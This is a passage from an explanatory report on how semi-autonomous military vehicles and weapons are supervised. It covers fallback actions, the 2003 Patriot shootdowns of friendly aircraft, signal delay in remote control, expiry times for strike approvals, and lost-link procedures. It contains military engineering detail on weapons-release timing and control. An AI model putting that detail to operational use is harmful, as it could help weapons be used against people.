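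McFarlane calls these guidelines tentative. Most of the players were students, and the puzzles were unrelated to the game, whereas a vehicle's question often concerns the mission the operator is already working on.

### Choosing a fallback action

If the operator doesn't answer within the time limit, the vehicle needs a fallback action. Each of the five main options can be the wrong choice in some situations.

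| Fallback action | Reasonable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The vehicle is under cover or has fuel to spare, and the situation is changing slowly | The vehicle is under fire, or an aircraft is short of fuel |
| Withdraw | The way back is open and nobody needs the vehicle to stay | The way back is more exposed, or people lose protection or help |
| Ask another operator | That operator is free and has the same picture and authority | The deadline would pass before a second answer came |
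| Ask a commander | The decision needs more authority or a wider view | The commander knows less about the scene, or takes too long |
| Proceed | An operator has already authorized the action, or it is easy to undo | The action would use force that nobody has approved |

Holding can use up the other options, even though it seems the most cautious choice. Suppose a drone has fuel for 40 minutes, is 25 minutes from its base and must land with 5 minutes of fuel in reserve. It can circle for up to 10 minutes while it waits for an answer and still land with its reserve intact. If it waits 15 minutes, it will land with empty tanks. The request should therefore carry a deadline of 10 minutes or less, and a headwind on the way back would shorten that.

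A ground vehicle can lose its options much faster, because a truck that stops in the open to wait for an answer gives enemy artillery a stationary target. Designers should also treat holding fire and holding position as separate actions, since an armed vehicle that gets no permission to shoot can hold its fire and still drive behind a building.

Drones usually withdraw as a fallback, and many fly back to their launch point when the battery runs low. Agrawal and colleagues discussed an exception with the U.S. Navy for floating drones that search for sailors who have fallen overboard. If a drone has found someone and no other drone or rescue crew is nearby, the system switches off the automatic return. The drone stays until its battery runs out, then lands on the water and serves as a beacon. A human can overrule this and bring the drone home.

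A vehicle can try several fallbacks in turn, but each attempt leaves less time for the next. If a scout vehicle has to be behind cover within 60 seconds and needs 25 seconds to get there, it has 35 seconds to ask for an answer. It could give its own operator 20 seconds and a second operator 15, but the second operator would have to understand the scene from scratch in that time. The software should cancel the first request when it sends the second, or the vehicle might receive two conflicting answers. If the link has failed, asking someone else will usually fail too, which leaves only the actions the vehicle can take alone.

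### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The shootdowns are among the best-documented cases of people supervising a weapon that can fire by itself, although Patriot is not a semi-autonomous vehicle.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes in identification are more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, that changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for people to manage each step. The Army came out of the war trusting the mode. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and more than a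 decade later a member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened".

The first aircraft was a British Tornado bomber, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

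The British inquiry found many contributing causes:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew did not know about it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
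- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, and had a poor picture of the airspace.
- Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and paid little attention to false alarms.

If the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. U.S. Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

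After this, commanders wanted a further check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, the radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, instead found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

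The standby order was a hold, and nobody had thought through how it would end. In effect, it turned a veto design into an approval design in which the same word meant both "get ready" and "fire".

The official summary differs from Hawley's account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found that two batteries and the command center each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each report made people at the other posts more confident, and the center then ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, whereas Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The accounts agree that people at several posts accepted a false classification and that agreement between posts was not independent confirmation.

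The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between air defense systems, and operating methods that did not suit the war. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

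When so many friendly aircraft are in the air, operators should not blindly trust the alarms from even a very accurate classifier. If it mistook just 1 sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Two of Patriot's 11 actual engagements were against friendly aircraft.

Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required its own approval for each engagement. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone could get permission, and writes that it took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so the arrangement went untested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

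The Defense Science Board called for more operator control over the system's major actions, and for new software, displays and training to support it. In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, the U.S. Army reported that it had added satellite radios at battalion level and improved the software that identifies and classifies aircraft. Instructors began training crews on cases like those of 2003 and showing them how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that training had not become much longer, and that crews in later tests still made the same kinds of mistakes when events did not go as scripted.

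### Whether a few seconds to object allow real judgment

The Patriot cases are evidence against one argument for veto designs, that a human remains in control as long as someone can stop the weapon. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, far more than the few seconds a fast veto would allow, and still accepted the computer's mistake. They had few means of discovering it because they lacked a set of codes and a good picture of the airspace, and their training had prepared them to believe the symbol on the screen.

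To exercise judgment, an operator needs information independent of the machine's classification, enough time to compare the two, and enough experience to know when the machine tends to be wrong. A few seconds may be enough for an alert expert who has been following the track for several minutes, but are unlikely to be enough for someone who has just looked up. An Army general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

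Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably, because they are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. Military rules required "positive human control" of air defense systems but never clearly defined the term. He writes that in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be effectively fully automated.

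An armed force could test the claim directly by inserting wrong proposals into exercises without telling the operators. If operators veto wrong proposals no more often than right ones, the veto adds delay without adding judgment. If they veto most of the wrong ones and few of the right ones, the veto works as intended, at least under the conditions of the exercise.

The main reply is that fast incoming missiles leave no time for a slower option. Hawley accepts this for large ballistic missile attacks, in which operators could not keep up if they checked each shot. In one such attack in 2025, according to Janes, Iran fired seven missiles at Al-Udeid air base in Qatar and then another 12, of which the defenders intercepted 11. A crew that spent 10 seconds checking each of those 12 in turn would need two minutes, and would launch the last interceptors late or not at all.

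This is a good argument for letting a machine fire without approval for each shot, but it does not show that the person with the veto is exercising judgment. If there is no time to judge each shot, a commander has to make the human decision earlier, when choosing whether to switch on automatic mode, against which threats, in what area and for how long. The commander may have hours to consider which friendly aircraft will be flying there.

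The argument also applies only if the object on the screen is a missile, and the crews got that wrong in 2003. Hawley's early studies found automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because the software handled ambiguous cases badly.

Allowing automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, and requiring approval for everything else, would probably not have saved either aircraft on its own. The F/A-18 was shot down because of a track that the system had labeled a ballistic missile, and according to the British account, the missile crew itself decided to fire on the Tornado.

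Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that design choices made before a weapon reaches its users largely determine whether oversight can be meaningful. Patriot's automatic mode, for instance, was mostly all or nothing, and operators had few ways to influence how it chose targets. But the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked codes and communications equipment because of deployment failures, which the Army could have corrected before the battery started work.

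## How signal delay affects remote control

A vehicle's operator sees the scene as it was a moment ago, and the scene changes again before the operator's command arrives. The round-trip delay is a fraction of a second over a good radio link but can reach several seconds over a satellite. Such a delay makes steering much harder, because each correction depends on seeing the effect of the last one, but it hardly matters when a truck has stopped in front of a fallen tree.

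### Where the delay comes from

The vehicle's camera captures an image, and a computer compresses it. A radio or satellite link carries the data, often through relays, to another computer that decompresses and displays the image. The operator's command then travels back to the vehicle, and the steering or engine takes time to respond.

Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, measured these parts of the delay on an electric car that they drove remotely over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg City. They timed the video by putting a running clock in front of the car's camera, placing the operator's screen next to the clock and filming both.

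| Part of the delay | Measured time |
|---|---|
| Camera to operator's screen | 202 milliseconds on average, at times over 300 |
| Command to the car and reply | 47 milliseconds on average |
| Network alone, both ways | 28 milliseconds |
| Steering response, including the network | up to 750 milliseconds |

The figure for video delay is accurate only to about 50 milliseconds. Even so, most of the delay must come from capturing, compressing and displaying the picture, because the network round trip took only 28 milliseconds in a test with 128-kilobyte packets, so a faster network would have made little difference. Most of the steering lag came from the car's own steering system. Testouri and colleagues considered the car safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h.

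The distance a vehicle travels during a signal delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 meters per second, a car travels 1.7 meters in 202 milliseconds. If it were heading for a pedestrian and the operator reacted instantly, it would still travel about 4 meters before it began to brake with a round-trip delay of half a second, and 17 meters with a delay of two seconds.

Links in the field can have longer delays than city 5G. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured typical delays of 0.18 to 0.55 seconds on a long-distance video link in an industrial district, depending on terrain and radio interference (*Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays*, 2022).

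### Why satellite control is slower

A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator, at an altitude of 35,786 kilometers. A signal from an operator to an aircraft has to go up to the satellite and down again, which at the speed of light takes at least

2 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.24 seconds

Even with better electronics, a round trip takes at least 0.48 seconds when the operator's ground station and the aircraft are both directly below the satellite. If the satellite is near the horizon for both, each leg is about 41,700 kilometers long, and the minimum rises to 0.28 seconds one way and 0.56 seconds for the round trip.

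Processing and ground networks add to the signal delay. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a typical one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for aircraft under satellite control, or 0.5 to 2 seconds for a round trip. The 2-second upper end matches the delay that SatNews (2009) reported for the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed American drone.

*A Division of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a much higher figure, a six-second satellite delay, from Maj. Craig Babbitt, who commanded a squadron in Southwest Asia that launched the MQ-1 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor. It is unclear whether he meant one way or a round trip, but either would be well above Thirtyacre's range. A second geostationary hop in each direction would add only about half a second, too little to explain the difference. Babbitt may have included slow video processing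 or the time the aircraft took to respond visibly, or he may have been describing an unusually long delay. Two seconds is the better-supported figure for a slow round trip.

### Why local crews flew takeoffs and landings

For many years, two crews shared each Predator or Reaper flight. Clausen describes the handovers in *Flying the RPA mission*. A launch and recovery crew near the runway took off using a direct radio link, powered up the aircraft's satellite terminal and climbed to the handover altitude. A crew in the United States then took control by satellite, flew the mission and brought the aircraft back toward the base, where the local crew took over again and landed it. In Babbitt's squadron, the local crew flew the aircraft within 25 miles of the base.

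McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator* quotes a pilot who called signal delay "not optimal for taking off and recovering aircraft". AFCENT, the U.S. Air Force command for the Middle East, explained that takeoff and landing need constant small control inputs, which even a slight delay could disrupt.

The U.S. Navy tested the effect of signal delay by adding it to simulated landings of the Predator and the Pioneer, a smaller reconnaissance drone. The test crews crashed the simulated aircraft hundreds of times. Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing* quotes a Pioneer operator: "I make my input but it doesn't respond, so I input more." Then all the inputs took effect at once, and the operator overcorrected in the other direction.

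A simple textbook model explains the overcorrection. Let *θ* be the error in the vehicle's heading. The operator corrects it at a rate proportional to the error on the screen, which is *τ* seconds old:

d*θ*/d*t* = −*k θ*(*t* − *τ*)

Here *k* measures how strongly the operator corrects, and *τ* is the total delay. If *kτ* is below about 0.37, the heading error shrinks smoothly to zero. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the vehicle swings past the right heading and back but eventually settles. Above 1.57, each swing is bigger than the last. With *k* at 1 per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds causes no swings, a delay of 1 second causes swings that die out, and a delay of 2 seconds causes swings that grow until the vehicle crashes. Because *τ* includes the operator's reaction time, the limits on the link's own delay are lower.

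The model also shows why slowing down helps a ground vehicle. At half the speed, the same steering angle turns the vehicle half as fast. This halves *k*, so the operator can tolerate twice the delay.

Thirtyacre tested how signal delay affected 29 fighter pilots in simulated dogfights, using six round-trip delays from 0 to 1.25 seconds. Pilots scored 1 when they were directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 when they were directly in front. A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and many pilots did not notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in fights that started at high speed and by 0.47 in those that started at low speed. In earlier trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

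A dogfight is harder to fly than an ordinary landing, so these limits do not apply directly to landing a Reaper. The pilots also had a better aircraft than their opponent, so Thirtyacre relies on the fall in scores rather than the scores themselves. But a two-second delay is far enough above the limit that a local landing crew was a sensible precaution.

### What automatic landing and low orbits changed

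The Air Force has since given the Reaper an autopilot that can handle takeoff and landing by itself. AFRC's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* describes the test squadron's demonstration, in which the crew controlled the aircraft by satellite from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The autopilot makes the small corrections on board, without satellite delay, but a human crew still has to ensure flight safety.

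Taking off and landing via satellite saves a great deal of equipment and travel. Operations away from home used to require about 55 maintainers, along with control stations and antennas, but recent exercises needed only 10 people and a pallet and a half of gear, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. Nuzzi's video *11th ATKS SLR Touch and Go* (2024) shows crews training for this method, which lets them start, taxi, take off and land an aircraft from a distant site.

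Low-orbit satellites reduce the delay. A signal sent up to a satellite at 1,000 kilometers and back down travels at least 2,000 kilometers, which takes about 7 milliseconds, compared with 240 through a geostationary satellite. The signal must also cross the distance between operator and aircraft through other satellites or ground cables, which adds at least 40 milliseconds when the aircraft is 12,000 kilometers away.

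General Atomics and the Air National Guard flew a Reaper using a control link through low-orbit satellites in December 2022. The company, which makes the Reaper, said that early testing indicated a significant fall in latency and that crews could use the link in all phases of flight, but it gave no figures (Seapower, 2023). A test manager told the National Guard that a satellite upgrade for the Reaper would cut transmission time by a factor of 10. Cutting a full two-second round trip by that much would leave 0.2 seconds, less than the delay that Thirtyacre's pilots failed to notice. The reduction probably doesn't apply to the whole round trip, because a faster link does not speed up video compression or the display.

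### How delay affects drivers

Zhang and colleagues had people drive a simulated vehicle around a 622-meter loop with six turns, at fixed delays of up to one second. They recruited nine people and discarded the results of one who drove too slowly. The drivers had to finish quickly while staying close to the center line. The table shows changes relative to driving without delay. The researchers measured deviation as the area between the vehicle's track and the center line. The deviation in the table is this area divided by the length of the loop, assuming that the area is in square meters.

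| Delay | Extra time per loop | Extra average deviation | Significantly more steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | 2 seconds (not significant) | 0.2 meters (not significant) | No |
| 400 milliseconds | 16 seconds | 0.4 meters | No |
| 600 milliseconds | 23 seconds | 0.5 meters | Yes |
| 800 milliseconds | 29 seconds | 0.8 meters | Yes |
| 1,000 milliseconds | 40 seconds | 1.0 meter | Yes |

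A valid run had to average at least 18 km/h, or about two minutes per loop, so an extra 40 seconds is a large increase. An extra meter of deviation can put a vehicle in the next lane or, on a forest track, in a ditch.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied short delays in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*. Ten people steered a simulated robot with a joystick while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers delayed the joystick commands by up to half a second. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly at delays of between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain signals associated with workload changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, so people may be working harder to compensate even when the delay is too short to visibly affect their driving.

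The brain signals did not change significantly between delays of 400 and 500 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how much effort people can make, and suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay. The evidence for such a limit is weak, because the study tested only ten people and only one delay above 400 milliseconds. In the driving experiment, performance kept getting worse as the delay increased to one second.

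Signal delay can cause a remotely controlled vehicle to cross a lane border even at low speed. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), a vehicle without delay compensation moved along a banked road at 1.2 meters per second, about walking pace. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, one of its wheels crossed the border by 15 centimeters. The vehicle travels only 60 centimeters during that delay, so an operator cannot assume that a low speed is safe.

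Video delay and command delay also add up. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports lane-keeping simulations with 30 runs at each delay setting. Lane deviation grew more than proportionally with video delay, and adding command delay made the vehicle less stable and ended more runs early.

The experiments above that specify their delays all kept them constant during a run, but delays on real links vary. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research finding that remote driving tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. Drivers can learn how early to turn when the delay is constant, but when it varies, the same steering movement takes effect sooner on one bend than on the next. However, that finding doesn't isolate the effect of variation, because the delays also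 differ in size. An experiment could isolate it by comparing a constant delay of 400 milliseconds with one that varies around the same average.

Engineers can make a varying delay constant by holding early messages back. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey, describes estimating an upper limit for the delay from network statistics and using that limit as a "virtual" constant delay. On the radio link in the industrial district, this would mean treating every message as if it took 0.55 seconds, including those that arrived in 0.18. The vehicle would respond predictably, but the delay would be long enough to slow drivers significantly. Messages that took longer than the estimated limit would still arrive late.

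### Moving and waiting

Most people who operate a robot with a signal delay use a strategy called move-and-wait. They make a short movement, stop until the screen shows the result, and then move again. They never correct an error that an earlier command is already correcting, so the swings in the textbook model do not develop.

A task takes longer when the operator has to wait for the signal after each movement. Suppose a robot needs 20 movements of 2 seconds each to get through a ruined building. A round-trip delay of half a second adds 10 seconds of waiting to the 40 seconds of movement. A delay of 2 seconds adds 40 seconds, which doubles the total to 80 seconds, not counting the operator's thinking time. If an enemy is watching, the robot is exposed for twice as long as it would be with no delay.

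A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, but Thirtyacre saw what might be a "dynamic" form of the strategy, in which pilots made a maneuver and concentrated on completing it before they looked properly at the opponent again. This helped them control the aircraft, but they lost awareness of the fight.

### Predictive displays and planned paths

A predictive display shows operators where the vehicle should be by now. The software uses the last known position, the commands sent since then and a model of the vehicle to estimate its current position and heading. When the operator turns the wheel, the image responds immediately. *Predictive Feedback Augmentation for Manual Control of a UAV with Latency* (Cox and Wong, 2018) adapts the idea for drones from client-side prediction, which online games use to hide network delay.

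Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dybvik and colleagues in which a simple predictive display improved the performance of 57 participants by 20 percent. Thirtyacre recommends such displays and automatic airspeed control for remotely flown fighters.

A predictive display is only as accurate as its model of the vehicle's motion. If a truck's wheels slip on mud, the operator sees it turning while it is sliding straight ahead. The display also cannot show anything the camera has not yet sent, such as a child who stepped onto the road a quarter of a second ago. By making steering easier, it can encourage an operator to drive faster, even though the delay in seeing new obstacles stays the same.

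Another remedy is to send the vehicle a destination or a path and let it steer itself. Cox and Wong give the example of telling an aircraft to go to a set of coordinates instead of telling it to roll left. The onboard computer then makes all the quick corrections without any link delay. But Zhang and colleagues note that choosing the points adds to the operator's workload, that the vehicle's speed fluctuates if the next point comes late, and that operators often cannot see well enough to choose a path free of obstacles.

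Researchers have tried combining manual and automatic steering. The operator steers as usual, and a neural network on the vehicle predicts the intended path from the delayed steering and pedal movements and a laser scan of the surroundings. It discards the part of the path that is already in the past and passes the rest to an automatic steering system.

In the driving experiment, this method recovered 30 percent of the performance lost to delay at 400 milliseconds, 49 percent at 600, 41 percent at 800 and 27 percent at 1,000. Each figure is an average of the results for time, deviation and steering effort. At 200 milliseconds, drivers did slightly worse with the method than without it, because they could already cope with the delay and the prediction added errors.

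The network's errors grow the further ahead it predicts. The predicted position was off by an average of 18 centimeters at half a second and 86 centimeters at two seconds. Of the one-second predictions, 0.6 percent were off by more than two meters. The network learned from simulated driving on marked roads, so its predictions could be much worse on rubble or on a track through a minefield, where an error of two meters could destroy the vehicle.

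### Sharing control with the vehicle

Software can also decide from moment to moment whether to wait for the operator. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) studies an unmanned aircraft that meets another aircraft while its remote pilot is connected by a link with a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. The onboard computer can avoid the other aircraft on its own, but the pilot may prefer a different maneuver.

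Like the office assistant Friday, the system uses a Markov decision process to plan the handover. It calculates in advance how long the aircraft can safely wait for the pilot's command, given the distance, height, speed and heading of the other aircraft. If the command arrives within that time, the software keeps the type of maneuver the pilot chose, such as a right turn, but recalculates it for the present positions because the aircraft have moved in the meantime. If the time runs out, the onboard system acts alone.

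In 10,000 simulated encounters, waiting caused no near collisions, and the system used pilots' commands 15.81 percent more than an onboard system working alone. On average, the aircraft could follow the pilot's preferred approach in 84 percent of cases. The fast-time simulations ran too quickly for real pilots to take part. The calculation also relies on fixed probabilities for how the other aircraft will turn, climb or change speed, which would not hold for an enemy drone trying to ram the aircraft.

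Reinterpreting a late command suits collision avoidance because the pilot wants the aircraft to survive, and the computer is programmed to protect it and is allowed to act alone if necessary. It would be dangerous with a weapon. If an operator approves an attack on one truck and it drives away, the software must not look for a similar truck nearby.

### Showing how an answer ages

LAVQA, built by Xie and colleagues, divides the road into small cells to draw its collision-risk overlay. For each cell, it calculates the probability of a collision if the car gets there after a given delay. Dangerous cells appear in red, and the red area spreads and moves with the predicted traffic as the delay grows.

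Each test consisted of 100 simulated trials in which a computer acted as the operator and braked when it estimated the collision risk to be above 30 percent. The collision rates below are for merging and for turning right.

| Total delay | Merging, without overlay | Merging, with overlay | Right turn, without overlay | Right turn, with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | 100% | 16% | 81% | 9% |
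| 300 milliseconds | 100% | 37% | 83% | 34% |
| 400 milliseconds | 100% | 66% | 97% | 73% |

The benefit shrinks quickly as delay grows because the danger develops fast. In the merging scenario, the true risk of a collision rose from almost nothing to its peak in about 0.3 seconds. The total delay includes the operator's response, and a real person would need more than 0.4 seconds just to read the question. With delays of several seconds, the overlay might mainly show that no "go" answer is safe. That would still be useful if it led the operator to answer "wait" or to let the car judge the gap itself.

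### Putting an expiry time on approvals

An approval is out of date if the scene has since changed in a way that would alter the operator's decision. Xie and colleagues' software can recognize some outdated answers, such as an instruction to drive to a point that the car has already passed. Software cannot recognize an outdated approval to fire in the same way, because the weapon can still fire at a truck after a bus has pulled up beside it. The approval therefore needs an expiry time, after which the vehicle ignores it.

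A vehicle that rejects old approvals should measure an approval's age from when the camera took the picture. Suppose a picture takes half a second to reach the operator, who studies it for 12 seconds and approves an attack, and the approval takes another half second to reach the vehicle. Counted from when the operator pressed the button, the approval is half a second old, but the picture it was based on is 13 seconds old. With a 10-second limit, the vehicle would reject the approval only if it counted from the picture.

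The vehicle can check how much time has passed between a picture and the operator's answer without matching its clock to the operator's. It puts its own time on each picture, and the operator's equipment copies that time into the answer. When the answer arrives, the vehicle compares the copied time with its own clock. Testouri and colleagues measured their car's command delay similarly, by having the car return the time stamp on each command.

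How soon a vehicle must launch a missile after photographing the target depends on how quickly someone could enter the danger area. Suppose a picture shows a military truck with 200 meters of empty road on either side, and the missile would endanger anyone within 40 meters of the truck. A bus just outside the picture, traveling at 20 meters per second, could enter the danger area in (200 − 40) ÷ 20 = 8 seconds. If the missile takes 5 seconds to arrive, the vehicle has to launch it within 3 seconds of taking the picture. A round-trip signal delay of one second would leave the operator 2 seconds to decide, which is hardly enough time to make a judgment.

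A wider view would give the operator more time to decide than a faster link would. If the operator could see 600 meters of empty road on either side, the bus would need 28 seconds to cover that distance, leaving the operator 22 seconds to decide. Cutting the link delay from one second to a tenth of a second would add only 0.9 seconds. However, this calculation covers only road traffic, and a person could walk out of a house beside the truck at any time.

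If the time limit on an approval were shorter than the link delay plus the operator's thinking time, the vehicle would reject every approval. The vehicle could then send a new picture and ask the operator to confirm that nothing important has changed, which should take less time than the original decision. If the confirmation also arrives too late, the vehicle must not fire. An enemy can therefore prevent an attack by delaying messages, but cannot make the vehicle act on an outdated approval.

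## What vehicles do when the link is lost

When the link breaks, the vehicle cannot send requests to its operator or receive replies, so it has to follow instructions already stored on board. These instructions, called the lost-link procedure, take effect once the break has lasted longer than a preset limit.

A control link has an uplink, which carries commands to the vehicle, and a downlink, which carries its position, condition and video back to the operator. If the uplink fails, the vehicle stops receiving messages and can react to the loss. If only the downlink fails, the operator's screen freezes while the vehicle carries on as usual. The operator could then deliberately stop transmitting to trigger the vehicle's lost-link procedure.

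### How a lost-link procedure works

The Shadow is a U.S. Army reconnaissance drone with a 20-foot wingspan that soldiers launch from a catapult. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a document on its flights in restricted airspace, describes a procedure with six states:

1. Signal missed. The aircraft stops receiving commands. It stays inside its assigned airspace, at least 500 feet above the ground.
2. Timer running. It waits 15 seconds in case the signal comes back.
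3. Link declared lost. It flies at 2,000 feet above the ground, or keeps its assigned altitude if that is lower.
4. Flight to a preset point. It heads straight for a place called the Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point.
5. Hold. It circles there for up to an hour, which gives the crew time to restore the link.
6. Ditch. If the hour runs out, the aircraft stops its engine and comes down by parachute.

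The engine stops first so it cannot damage the parachute. The parachute system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground, which is presumably why the aircraft waits at those heights. The system can also act earlier, after a catastrophic failure or if the aircraft leaves its area and the operator cannot intervene.

Other aircraft usually return to base, where a crew can take control over a direct radio link, according to *UAS Contingency Management* by Fern, Rorie and Shively. This makes sense for an aircraft under satellite control, because the direct link may still work when the satellite link has failed.

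Some procedures could start with a climb, because height extends the reach of a direct radio link. Over flat ground, the radio horizon in kilometers is about 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in meters. Climbing from 150 to 600 meters therefore increases the distance at which the aircraft can reach a ground antenna from about 50 to about 100 kilometers. The climb also makes the aircraft visible to enemy radar from farther away.

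### How long to wait before declaring the link lost

A longer lost-link timer keeps the vehicle from abandoning its mission over a brief dropout, but it also lets the vehicle keep going longer without control when the link really has failed.

Suppose a drone flies at 40 meters per second and has 40 short dropouts per flight. The dropouts last 4 seconds on average, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so longer ones are rarer. With a timer of *T* seconds, a dropout that outlasts the timer causes a false alarm, and the expected number of false alarms per flight is 40e^(−*T*/4).

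| Timer | False alarms per flight | Distance flown before the drone reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 11.5 | 200 meters |
| 15 seconds | 0.9 | 600 meters |
| 30 seconds | 0.02 | 1,200 meters |
| 60 seconds | almost none | 2,400 meters |

Raising the timer from 15 to 30 seconds cuts false alarms from about one per flight to one in 45 flights, but adds 600 meters of uncontrolled flight. Fewer false alarms are worth that added distance over an empty desert, but not beside a border. Real dropouts may last longer than those in this model, because a drone that flies behind a hill stays there for a while.

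The wait before an aircraft responds to a lost link matters less if the aircraft is on a route that everybody expects. Fern and colleagues had 12 retired air traffic controllers manage a busy simulated sector near Los Angeles that included one uncrewed aircraft. When the aircraft lost its link, it turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or continued along its programmed route, depending on the run. At 110 knots, it would cover 3.4 kilometers in one minute and 27 kilometers in eight.

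None of the lost-link procedures tested in the simulation significantly changed the controllers' workload, the flow of other traffic or the number of times two aircraft came too close together. Such events were most frequent when the aircraft turned back after one minute, at 0.83 per run compared with an average of 0.60 across all conditions, but with so few controllers the difference could be chance. The simulated aircraft followed its procedure every time, and the controllers knew beforehand that such aircraft might turn back or fly on.

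A ground vehicle that a human is steering remotely cannot wait 15 seconds before responding to a lost link. At 5 meters per second, it would travel 75 meters with nobody steering. It needs one timer of perhaps half a second, after which it brakes, and a much longer one, after which it stops waiting for the link to return and switches to another behavior.

Designers also have to decide what resets the timer. If a single message is enough, a link that delivers one message every 14 seconds will never trip a 15-second timer, even though nobody could steer the vehicle over such a link. The vehicle could instead measure what share of the expected messages arrived over the last 15 seconds. It could also wait for several seconds of steady signal before treating the link as restored, so that an intermittent link does not send it back and forth between its mission and its holding point.

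### Why a preset route goes out of date

The Shadow's crew has to enter the lost-link procedure in the mission plan before launch, so it chooses a holding point that suits the mission it expects to fly. If a commander then sends the aircraft somewhere else, a straight line from there to the holding point may cross a mountain, an airport approach or the path of friendly artillery shells.

The fuel calculation can also fail. Suppose a drone that loses its link is set to fly to a holding point at 120 km/h and circle there for an hour. If its mission area moves from 10 to 70 kilometers from that point, the flight there takes 35 minutes instead of 5, and the drone needs fuel for 95 minutes instead of 65. If it loses the link with 80 minutes of fuel left, it will run out 15 minutes before the hold is due to end.

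Crews can send a new holding point while the link works. Once the link is lost, the aircraft follows the lost-link route stored on board, and nobody can correct it. The safest arrangement would be for the aircraft to reject any change of mission until it has received and confirmed a matching lost-link route.

If the aircraft keeps flying its mission route after losing the link, as it did in some of the simulated runs, there is no mismatch between the mission and the fallback. But it then continues the mission unsupervised, possibly toward the jammer that cut its link. Sending drones to a fixed holding point is also risky, because an enemy who has seen a few of them circle there can put an air defense team underneath.

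A ground vehicle's return route can become impassable while the vehicle is out, for example if shelling destroys a bridge or a truck breaks down on the track.

### The Fire Scout that flew toward Washington

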